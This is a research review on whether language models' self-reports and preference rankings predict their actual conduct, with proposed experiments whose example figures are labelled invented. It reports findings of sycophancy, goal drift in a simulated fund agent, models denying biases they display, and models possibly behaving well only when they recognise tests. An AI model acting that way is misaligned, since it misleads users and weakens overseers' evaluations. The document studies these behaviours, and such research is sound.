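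Trhlik and colleagues describe a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances", meaning a separate set of preferences for each kind of task. They expect choices to repeat within a task and differ systematically between tasks, somewhat like if-then patterns in people. The shifts shared across models and the modest effects of rewording support this view. The correlation of 0.96 and the broad effect of training on insecure code count against any version in which the stances are largely separate. The view also does little to help forecast choices in an untested task, unless the forecaster knows which tested task it most resembles.

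The three accounts make different predictions about how a model would choose among the same 50 outcomes while drafting a legal memo, a task the study did not include.

| Account | Expected utilities in the legal memo |
|---|---|
| One value system with noise | The average from earlier tasks, apart from random error |
| A persistent character | Changes that suit the same character doing legal work |
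| A stance for each task | A new pattern, closest to that of the most similar task |

The evidence so far best fits a mixture in which a model's broad ranking holds across tasks but its finer preferences depend on the task. It is reasonable to say that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to rank saving lives above money in all five versions, but any claim about how it ranks a human death against AI self-modification has to name the task.

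## When does what a model says predict what it does?

People's statements predict an act best when the question names that act. Most of the model studies described so far compared answers to broad questions with specific choices, so some of the weak agreement they found may come from that mismatch.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) also used broad questions. The researchers gave 12 models one questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-control, then set them tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards added points and bad ones subtracted them. In a test of sycophancy, a model judged a moral dilemma, then read the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers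 recorded whether it changed its judgment.

About 24% of the links between traits and conduct were statistically significant, more than the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Han and colleagues conclude that self-reported traits don't reliably predict what models do. However, a link that runs in the opposite direction can still be used for prediction once someone has noticed it. For example, a model might consistently give in to users less often when it describes itself as more agreeable.

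The design also made it hard for any link to appear. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. They looked for links between what a model said and what it did across its own runs, after controlling for prompt and temperature. Much of the remaining variation is random, and a questionnaire in one session can't predict random variation in another. Even a model that described its usual conduct perfectly and never departed from it would have shown no link.

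### Asking about the act itself

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models narrower questions. They adapted a questionnaire from the theory of planned behaviour, which asks about one specific act. A Big Five item might read "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while its counterpart in this questionnaire is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The models did the card game, the sycophancy test, an honesty task and an implicit-bias task. The honesty task compared their confidence in factual answers with their accuracy, and the implicit-bias task measured how far they paired social groups with stereotyped words.

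Each narrow questionnaire came in two opposite versions. For the card game, one described avoiding losses and the other going for gains. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model about 54 times across both versions and scored how well its conduct fitted the version it had rated. They then correlated the ratings with these scores across runs of the same model.

If a model always plays carefully and knows that it does, it will rate a careful policy high and a bold one low, and its play will fit the careful policy better. Its ratings will then correlate with fit even though its play never changes. The correlation therefore measures whether a model follows the policies it endorses more closely than those it doesn't. Like a profile correlation, it can be high for every model without showing which of two models is more careful.

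When the questionnaire and the task were in the same session, the correlation between them averaged 0.40 across the card game, sycophancy and honesty, close to the 0.47 that Armitage and Conner found between people's intentions and behaviour. The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing, and even the best had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07 on those three tasks. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

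Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the difference to the matching principle, and note that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific act. That probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison also favoured the narrow questionnaire because the Big Five has no opposite versions for each task. It could therefore measure only the small differences between runs of one model, which was also the problem with the 2025 study. A fairer test would compare how well each questionnaire predicts which of many models plays more carefully.

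The models also varied widely around the average of 0.40. Pooled over all tasks, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.53, meaning it tended to do the opposite of what it had just endorsed.

### What a new session removes

In these runs, the model's questionnaire answers were still in the conversation when it did the task. Nobody told it to act consistently, but items about playing carefully could influence how it played. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire in one session and the task in another. They kept the temperature, random seed and system prompt the same.

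| Task | Correlation in one session | In separate sessions | In separate sessions, with personas | Agreement between conduct in the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

What a model does can match what it said because the statement is still in its context and influences what it writes next. Kocielnik and colleagues call this context priming. The two can also match because training shaped both, in which case they should still match when the model can no longer read its earlier answers.

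To tell these causes apart, the researchers compared each model's answers and its conduct between the two arrangements. On sycophancy, the answers stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.59), but the conduct did not (−0.02). Models that had just rated a policy tended to adopt it, and they behaved differently without the ratings in view. This is good evidence of priming, and it means that the 0.47 mostly reflected the effect of the questionnaire.

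The average of −0.02 hides strong patterns in individual models. The correlation between conduct with and without the questionnaire was −0.96 for Qwen 235B, −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.89 for DeepSeek V3.1. If all 11 models count equally, the other eight must have averaged about 0.5. The questionnaire therefore seems to have almost completely reversed some models' usual conduct, while others behaved much as before. Someone who had watched each model without the questionnaire might have predicted quite well how it would behave with it.

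The honesty results are the best evidence that training produced the correlation between the models' answers and their conduct. Most of the correlation remained in the new session, and both the answers and the conduct were fairly stable. Kocielnik and colleagues still call the result provisional because the two versions of the honesty questionnaire weren't true opposites, so they couldn't check whether a tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of the question had produced it.

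The correlation for implicit bias also remained, but it was negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and show more of it. The result may instead come from the scoring. The models' bias hardly changed between arrangements, and a model that always endorses fairness and always pairs the words in a stereotyped way would get a strong negative correlation from the two opposite versions alone. If the scoring is the cause, the −0.66 means that models deny a bias they have, not that the models that deny it most are the most biased. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't take what a model says about its stereotypes at face value.

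Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall in separate sessions. Claude 4.5 Haiku fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen 235B had nearly the same correlation as Haiku in a single session, but it fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The single-session results therefore didn't show that Haiku's answers would still predict its conduct in a new session and Qwen's would not. Users rarely give a model a questionnaire just before they give it work, so the separate sessions are much closer to ordinary use.

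Asking a model to forecast its conduct doesn't obviously work better than asking what it intends to do. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted their own conduct less well than other models' self-descriptions did.

### Why personas changed the answers and not the acts

Perhaps the models' actions didn't match their answers because the two sessions shared only a temperature and a seed. Giving a model the same character in both sessions might make its actions match its answers more closely. Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model 30 short character descriptions, which varied in background, occupation and personality, and repeated the separate-session test with each description.

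The answers became more consistent between the two arrangements in three-quarters of the model-task combinations. But the link between statements and conduct did not return in any of the nine models that had lost it. The correlation rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell for honesty.

One plausible reason is that a character description bears directly on self-report questions but hardly at all on the tasks. Telling a model that it is a retired engineer, for example, gives it plenty of information for rating its own intentions but much less for deciding how many cards to turn over. Han and colleagues had already tried personas aimed at a single trait, which should avoid this problem. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness, but the effect on sycophancy ranged from none to a modest increase, depending on which of three methods Han and colleagues used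 to write the persona.

Personas can change choices, as they did in Huang and colleagues' dilemmas. Each option in those dilemmas expressed a particular value, so the model only had to recognise the one that fitted its persona. In the card game, no option is labelled "cautious" in that way. An assigned persona seems to carry over to conduct much more when the options openly display the trait than when the model has to work out what such a person would do.

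### Do preferred outcomes improve the work?

The acts discussed so far were picking an answer or playing a short game. People also show what they value by how hard they work for it. Researchers fit utilities to a model's choices between pairs of outcomes. If those utilities describe something like desires, the model should do better work when a good result would bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

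Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted each model's utilities for political policies and for saving the lives of animals, people from various countries and followers of various religions. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the models' preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

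Each model then entered an imaginary writing competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third, with everything else unchanged. The models wrote short essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the texts without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to test three other changes to the prompt.

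| First prompt, compared with second | How often the first text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, compared with low-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do its best, compared with no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, overall or for any model on any task. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models could do better, since a plain request to try harder produced longer and better texts. The interval allows a small effect, with the preferred side winning up to about 54% of the time, but an effect of that size would hardly help predict the quality of a particular essay.

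*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, argues that paired choices don't reveal the kind of desires that motivate people and animals, so odd preferences found this way are probably not a safety concern. It also proposes that we assume these models have no desires until someone shows otherwise.

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This answers the worry that the models ignored the sponsor, but it is weaker evidence that they believed the scenario, because a mention of bioweapons could disrupt a model's writing whether or not it believes the sponsor exists.

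Another reader asked how people behave in the same competition. The reply was that human data would be valuable but fell outside the project's scope and budget, and that the argument holds without them. I think this is the more serious objection. A professional translator might well produce the same translation whether the prize money goes to pandas or cockroaches, and nobody would conclude that she has no desires. Until people have taken the test, we don't know whether it detects desires in creatures that have them.

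The instructions may also have weakened any effect of the promised consequences. The prompt told the model to concentrate solely on the essay topic and not to mention the sponsor, so an obedient model would ignore the pandas. Urging the model to do its best is also an instruction, and the models followed it. On this reading, the experiment shows that instructions affect these models' writing far more than promised consequences do. That is useful for predicting what they will do, whether or not we conclude that they have desires.

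The null result had one exception. When the gap between two political policies was very large, the text for the preferred policy won more often. The post attributes this to worse writing for the disliked policies, since the writing for well-liked policies was no better than the writing for an unspecified outcome. If so, a model's ranking may help somewhat in predicting what will make it hold back, but help little in predicting what will make it try harder.

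### Giving advice and refusing it

Preferences that don't affect effort may still affect what a model recommends. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five models for the UK AI Security Institute. For every pair among 72 possible donation recipients, they asked each model which one it preferred and, in separate queries, which one a user should donate to.

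The two rankings correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. When asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the models suggested amounts that correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. They also refused more often to give advice when a comparison involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

So what a model says can still predict what it does in a new session. Here, though, the two questions are nearly the same. A model that says it prefers one charity and then recommends it has done little more than repeat itself. The request for advice also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have prompted the model to use its own ranking. Another model's ranking might have predicted the advice just as well.

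The models' stated preferences predicted their behavior less well as the task became less like the question used to elicit those preferences. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relation. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference. Together with the writing competition, this suggests that a model's ranking of outcomes predicts its recommendations well but its task performance poorly.

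Models' answers also fail to predict their choices in games with payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games. The last round requires no planning ahead, so how far ahead the model was thinking can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive. For a partner's payoff and for the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model.

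### Choosing a task and then doing it

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that preferences drive behaviour. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were stable, correlating at 0.88 when the researchers asked again. The models rated explaining code high and counting to a billion low.

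In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried out their choice. They tended to choose the one they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task had scored 12 points more on average. The link was statistically clear in every model but not necessarily strong. If the difference in the regression is in single rating points, as the size of the coefficients suggests, then in the model with the weakest link, a 12-point lead would raise the chance of choosing a task from 50% to about 55%, and a 50-point lead to about 69%.

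The ratings also correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with how well the models did the tasks, as judged by another language model. This is consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's findings, because they kept the task the same and changed the outcome, while Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks. As the reply to the commenter noted, a model's rating of a task may be a forecast of how well it will do. No model can count to a billion in one answer, so a low rating and a poor result would go together even in a system with no motivation.

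Nahum and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the task the same. Promising the model $1,000 raised its reported motivation and made it more likely to choose the task, but didn't consistently improve the work. Telling the model that the task was meaningless lowered its reported motivation, its effort and the quality of its work. As with personas, encouraging prompts changed the model's description of itself more reliably than its performance, while discouraging prompts changed both. Similarly, in the writing competition, harmful outcomes made the texts worse, but attractive ones didn't affect their quality.

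Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, dropped the ratings and recorded only choices. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks, and each model had to start work on the task it picked. For some professional tasks, the researchers cut the answer short to save money, without telling the models in advance.

In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. With lengths matched across tasks, they chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer and strongly avoided those to which the user probably wouldn't welcome an honest answer. Companies train assistants to be helpful and honest, but a summary based on those aims would have left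 this out.

Wang and colleagues call the choices revealed preferences because they have consequences for the model. The choices are therefore better evidence than answers about kayaks and coffee mugs, which have no such consequences. But the choices don't show why the model made them. A model might avoid a long sorting task because it is more likely to make a mistake, just as a low motivation rating may be a prediction of poor work.

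The study also includes a small test across contexts. The researchers let the models write about anything, then had a language model turn some of those texts into questions that would call for similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every kind of real question from Quora, so what the models wrote freely did predict which questions they would pick. But a language model wrote the preferred questions and people wrote the others. Wang and colleagues found separately that models prefer well-written prompts, so some of the preference may be for the prose.

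The prediction failed when the setting changed further. When the 20 models could write whatever they liked, they produced similar essays, and a labelling model classed 84% of the 400 as contemplative. When they had free time with tools for running code and searching the web, they did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The essays did not indicate these differences, so free writing is a poor basis for predicting what an agent with tools will do.

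### Keeping a goal over a long task

An agent at work usually has a goal that someone else has stated in the system prompt. This is the simplest summary of the goal, and it is very useful to a forecaster because the agent can read it too. But as the work goes on, the prompt makes up less and less of the text the model is reading.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how long such goals last. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news articles that favoured the opposite goal. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

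The researchers scored trades and not the agent's explanations, because models' accounts of their own goals may be inaccurate. Let *φ*ₑ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that serve its assigned goal, and *φ*ᵦ the share it puts there when nobody applies pressure. The goal drift is

*GD* = max(0, *φ*ᵦ − *φ*ₑ)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone, and 60% under pressure, has a drift of 0.2.

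When the prompt stated the goal plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Scores this high mean that the assigned goal no longer predicted the agents' trades well. The difference between the two goals suggests that the models already favoured low emissions, though the messages arguing for the environment may have been more persuasive.

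Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one reduced the drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Arike and colleagues report that every model drifted at least a little, but their formula would produce some drift from noise alone, because it counts a shortfall in one run but ignores a surplus in another. If an agent's share varied around its baseline with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average measured drift would be about 0.04 even if it hadn't drifted.

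In a second set of runs, the prompt told the agent to pursue the opposite goal for a while, as a step towards its real one. For example, an agent meant to reduce emissions might first have to build up the fund by pursuing profit. The longer this phase lasted, the more the agent tended to keep pursuing the temporary goal afterwards, in some cases by not selling stocks that the prompt had told it to sell. Arike and colleagues found evidence that models start to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions as the text grows longer. This resembles the priming in the sycophancy test, except that the agent is primed by its own trades instead of a questionnaire.

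Researchers may eventually be able to read an agent's goals from its internal activity instead of relying on what it says. Sen Sharma and colleagues could identify a coding model's next sub-goal this way before it acted. In the trading simulation, the same method might correctly show that the agent was about to buy for profit. But during the first phase, an agent that will return to its original goal and an agent that has lost it would both have profit as their next sub-goal. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to identify the longer-term goal.

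## What experiments would test a goal summary across contexts?

A good test would use a goal summary to predict the same agent's conduct in many contexts, and would compare it with simpler ways of predicting. Each study so far has done only part of this. Three experiments could do the rest. One would split the variation in agents' conduct into its sources, another would compare how well different forecasters predict that conduct, and a third would change what agents say they value. Nobody has run any of the three in full, and the figures in the worked examples are invented.

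### Three hypotheses

Suppose someone says that Dana, who could be a nurse or a language model that answers patients' messages, puts honesty before people's feelings. If a *general summary* is enough, Dana is blunter than others in every context, apart from random departures. If Dana needs a *conditional summary*, the description holds only with a condition attached, such as "except when the other person is frightened". If the *situation alone* predicts conduct just as well, nearly everyone is blunt in a safety inspection and gentle at a deathbed, and also knowing that the agent is Dana does not improve the forecast.

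The answer may differ between values, and between people and models. Studies of models give some support to each hypothesis. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) supports a general summary, but only for beliefs about individual cases, which are much narrower than goals. The study fitted one number to each case to represent what the model believed about it, then used that number to reconstruct the model's responses to 16 prompts asking for different outputs or decisions. For the most capable models, the reconstruction scored above 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

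In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), three models played ten personas in three games with different stories. The study measured how each persona's behaviour departed from the average in each game, then scored how well those departures matched across games. Five personas had positive scores in all three models. The "confident and decisive" persona scored 0.73 in a Llama model but −0.15 in GPT-OSS, so a general summary of that persona would hold across games for the Llama model but not for GPT-OSS. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) found that models expressed the same personality prompt differently in different conversations, and discusses whether this is inconsistency or the kind of adjustment people make. If models make the same adjustments each time they have the same kind of conversation, a conditional summary could include them.

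Some of Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the situation alone predicts a model's conduct well. On their test of cheating on tasks, a model's conduct across conditions correlated at 0.89 with the average conduct of other models, which leaves little for a summary of that model to add to the prediction.

### Splitting the variance

Researchers could put many agents in the same contexts and measure how much of the variation in conduct comes from differences between agents. Suppose 200 people and as many different models as possible each face ten contexts, with five chances in each context to act on each of four values. Each agent would then perform 200 acts. At the pace Huang and colleagues expected of their participants, a person would need more than three hours, so the researchers would have to spread the sessions over several days. The contexts should differ in features that recur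 elsewhere, such as whether anyone will check the result or whether the other person has power over the agent.

For each value, the researchers would describe every act with the equation

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + *s*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼₖ

Here *Y*ᵢⱼₖ is how strongly agent *i* expresses the value on item *k* in context *j*, and *μ* is the overall average. The term *a*ᵢ is the agent's lasting difference from other agents, *c*ⱼ is the context's effect on all agents, *s*ᵢⱼ is the agent's own shift in that context, and *e*ᵢⱼₖ is noise. A general summary describes *a*ᵢ. A conditional summary also describes part of *s*ᵢⱼ, and a description of the situation helps to predict *c*ⱼ.

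The repeated items separate *s* from *e*. If Dana is unusually honest on one item during an inspection, this may be chance. If she is unusually honest on all five items there, but not elsewhere, she is probably reacting to the inspection.

Now set aside *c*, which moves all agents alike. Suppose that *a* makes up 0.20 of the remaining variance, *s* makes up 0.30 and noise makes up 0.50. Two acts by the same agent would then correlate at 0.50 in the same context and at 0.20 in different contexts. Averaging divides each unwanted source of variance by the number of conditions it covers. Over 10 contexts with 5 items each, the shifts contribute 0.30/10 = 0.03 and the noise contributes 0.50/50 = 0.01, so the average has a reliability of

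0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03 + 0.01) ≈ 0.83

This calculation belongs to generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies it to scores averaged over several language models and prompts.

A reliability of 0.83 means that if the researchers repeated the study with ten other contexts, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.83. But a forecaster often wants to know what an agent will do in one new context. Let the agent's true score there be the average it would reach over unlimited items. This true score has a variance of 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, and it shares only the 0.20 with the earlier average. The correlation between them is therefore

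0.20 / √(0.24 × 0.50) ≈ 0.58

At that correlation, a bet on which of two agents will score higher in the new context wins about 70% of the time. The summary is stable, yet it predicts any one new context only modestly. The same 50 items give quite different results when researchers spread them over more or fewer contexts:

| Contexts × items in each | Reliability across contexts | Correlation with the true score in one new context |
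|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 10 × 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 50 × 1 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A researcher who used only one context could easily miss the problem, because repeating the 50-item test in that context would give a correlation of 0.98. More data cannot raise a general summary's correlation above 0.63, but a conditional summary could do better. If half the variance in shifts came from a condition that the forecaster could recognise in the new context, the maximum correlation would rise to √(0.35/0.50), or 0.84.

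*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over more items and wordings reduces the noise they introduce, but not the effect of a choice made once for the whole study, such as the temperature or the scoring method. The researchers should therefore repeat part of the experiment with other settings and report how much the shares of variance change.

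### Variance results so far

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) split the variance in agents' performance into effects of the model, the task, the benchmark and the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks accounted for at most 0.4% of the variance, although a separate term covered differences between whole benchmarks. Conduct that expresses values may be less uniform across tasks, because ability helps with most of them, while honesty can be an advantage in one and a disadvantage in another.

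Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, ran a study close to the proposed experiment, using tasks that agents had performed. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. They measured 318 features, such as how often an agent planned and what sorts of words it used, and removed the average effects of the task and the scaffold. Of these features, 179 repeated within a task. The models also ranked somewhat similarly across tasks on 118 of the 179, and 79 of those 118 distinguished the models clearly enough to keep.

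Models do differ in ways that carry over between tasks, but only a quarter of the features passed every test, and the test for agreement across tasks required an average correlation of just 0.3. The features that passed also describe working habits more than values. For example, the "responsible" factor mostly reflects how often a model writes words like "we", "you" and "please". The models' descriptions of themselves were little help here too. Self-reported extraversion correlated at 0.07 with the "energetic" factor, which Zhao and colleagues considered its closest match.

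*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,001 psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users in different contexts and reports that 74% of the variation was within people and 26% between them. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) reanalyses the same data, which contain three posts per user from different forums. After correcting for the noise from having so few posts, it estimates that about 1% of the variation in the Big Five traits was between people.

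Simple arithmetic shows how such a large drop could happen. Suppose users don't differ and posts vary only by chance, with a variance of 1. Users' three-post averages would still have a variance of 1/3, which is 25% of the sum of 1/3 and 1. If Harry and colleagues calculated their 26% from the spread of such averages, nearly all of it could be chance.

The corrected result doesn't show that situations determine how people behave. With one post per user in each forum, we can't separate a user's lasting reaction to a forum from noise in a single post or its scoring. People also choose which forums to join. Even if differences between users account for only 1.3% of the variance, the average that Harry and Feng found for the five traits, users' averages over 100 posts would correlate at about 0.57 with their averages over another 100. Collecting five posts from each user in each forum would show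 how much of the remaining 99% comes from lasting reactions to forums.

### A forecasting contest

A variance split shows how much a summary could predict. To test how much forecasters can predict with it, the researchers would run a contest, recording each agent's conduct in eight of the ten contexts and keeping the other two hidden. They would hide whole contexts because a forecaster could predict new items from a familiar context without a summary that generalises.

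Forecasters could be people, statistical models or a language model that is not under test. For each act in the hidden contexts, they would give a probability that the agent will do it. Every forecaster would read a description of the situation. Some would get nothing else, while others would also get one of these:

- how often other agents did the act in that situation
- the agent's own statement of its values
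- a summary of the agent's past conduct, without conditions
- a summary of the same length with if-then conditions

A 100-word limit would prevent a summary from including a full record of past conduct. More groups of forecasters would get the group average along with either the statement or the summary, to show whether either adds information beyond the average. Another group would unknowingly get a summary of the wrong agent. If its forecasts were just as good, the summary would be describing agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar when they compared models' predictions about themselves with other models' conduct. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the conduct of the model that made them and at 0.25 with the conduct of other models.

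The contest would use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the agent does the act and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the agent does the act and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose 70% of agents tell the truth in a certain situation. A forecaster who knows only this will predict 70% for every agent, with an average squared error of 0.21. Another forecaster has summaries that divide the agents into two equal groups, in which 85% and 55% tell the truth. Her average squared error is about 0.19, roughly 11% lower. If the contest counted only correct guesses, her summaries would look worthless, because "truth" is still the best guess for every agent and both forecasters would be right 70% of the time.

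Blandfort and Pawar's study is the closest to this contest for models. They chose the best settings for each prediction method on one part of their data, then scored the method once on the rest. They also left out tests on which a model's conduct hardly varied or was too noisy to predict. The contest should copy both precautions. However, most of the conditions they held back came from the same tests as the others, whereas the contest would hold back whole contexts.

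They also found that past conduct can be a poor predictor even when the situations look similar. They had a language model write new scenarios resembling each test, then used the tested models' behavior in those scenarios to forecast their conduct on the real tests. The forecasts correlated with actual conduct at only 0.14 on average. The exception was a test of whether agents turn against the people they work for, where the correlation was 0.56.

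### Changing the stated value

A summary could predict conduct only because training or upbringing shaped both. To test this, researchers in the third experiment would change a stated value and check whether conduct also changes.

In people, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to write several times over a month about why a value matters to them, while the rest write about something neutral. They would then measure the stated value, and later observe conduct in contexts the writing never mentioned. They could compare the change in conduct with the change in the stated value. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran gathered, behaviour changed a little over half as much as intentions did. Values are less specific than intentions, so a smaller ratio would not be surprising.

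Researchers could train copies of a model to rate a value higher on a questionnaire, without showing them any examples of conduct, and see whether their conduct changes. Telling a model to be honest would be a weaker test, because an instruction can change the statement and the act separately. The researchers should also train some copies on acts alone and see whether their statements change. Schwartz's circle places benevolence opposite power, so a copy that rates benevolence higher should rate power lower relative to it. If both ratings rise equally, the copy may have learned only to agree more.

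Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own conduct to improve their self-predictions. The predictions improved for the kind of conduct covered in training, but the training also changed that conduct, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training. Researchers testing a goal summary should therefore measure conduct both before and after training, and include copies trained on something unrelated.

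In the nearest existing work, *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and Su directly changed the internal activity of a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights. For each Big Five trait, they generated 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one high in the trait and one low. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that were active more often in one kind of reaction. They then strengthened or reversed a chosen feature while the model advised users in new situations. The table shows how often the model picked an option high in the trait.

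| Trait | Feature pushed down | No change | Feature pushed up | Persona prompt, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.61 and 0.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.82 and 0.86 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.21 and 0.57 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.13 and 0.22 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 and 0.62 |

All five features moved choices in the expected direction, and the model gave usable answers at least 94% of the time. But the effect on openness was tiny, and an ordinary persona prompt produced a wider range for both extraversion and openness. The same features also changed results on a test of social skills. For example, raising agreeableness rather than lowering it improved anger management and ethical competence but made the model worse at some tasks that call for self-assertion. Zhang and colleagues consider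 these trade-offs consistent with research on people, but with so many skills and such a large literature, some matches would probably arise by chance.

The study is good evidence that one internal feature can influence choices in many situations. It doesn't test whether conduct follows stated values, since the model never described itself and all the choices were hypothetical. Its scores also combine results from all the situations. A feature that strongly changed choices in a third of them and had no effect in the rest would get the same score as one with a weak effect everywhere, although the two would need different summaries.

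### Controls

All three experiments need the same controls. Models should state their values and act in separate sessions, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that answers still in the context window can change what a model does next. People can't clear their memory between sessions, so researchers should leave several weeks between the questionnaire and the behavioral tasks, and have half the participants do the tasks first.

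Researchers should reverse half the questionnaire items to cancel the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured. They should also reverse the acts, so that honesty sometimes means speaking up and sometimes means declining to sign. The honest option should appear equally often in each position. Trhlik and colleagues tested for differences between countries using only choices that stayed the same when they swapped the options, which left about 80% of trials.

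The questionnaire should allow "it depends", but the contexts should force a choice, as in the version of Mahajan and colleagues' test where stated and enacted values agreed most closely. After choosing, people could rate how strongly they preferred their choice. Researchers could estimate the strength of a model's preference by repeating the item in new sessions.

At least half the acts should have consequences. People could give up their own money or free time. Models could work with tools in a closed copy of a real system, where their commands delete files or send messages to test accounts. A sacrifice is harder to design for a model, which has no money or free time to lose. The best substitute may be an act that conflicts with something training rewards, such as finishing the assigned job or pleasing the user.

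An agent that suspects a test may behave unusually well. Researchers can ask people afterwards what they thought the study was about, and can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, though the model may not write it down. Running each task in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and others as close as possible to ordinary work, would be more informative. Blandfort and Pawar had no such check, and they acknowledge that the best models may have seemed safe on some tests because they recognised them. The agents studied by Zhao and colleagues were also taking tests, since the records are of benchmark runs, although the paper describes them as coming from "the wild". If signs of a test do change an agent's conduct, the summary should include that as a condition, such as "honest when it expects to be checked", because this would be especially useful to a forecaster.

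### Matching people with models

A person is one agent, but one model can supply hundreds of personas. These personas share the same weights, so their errors are related, and counting each as a separate participant would make three models look like hundreds of agents. If scores from one model's personas correlate at 0.5, 30 of them provide about as much information about models in general as two unrelated models would.

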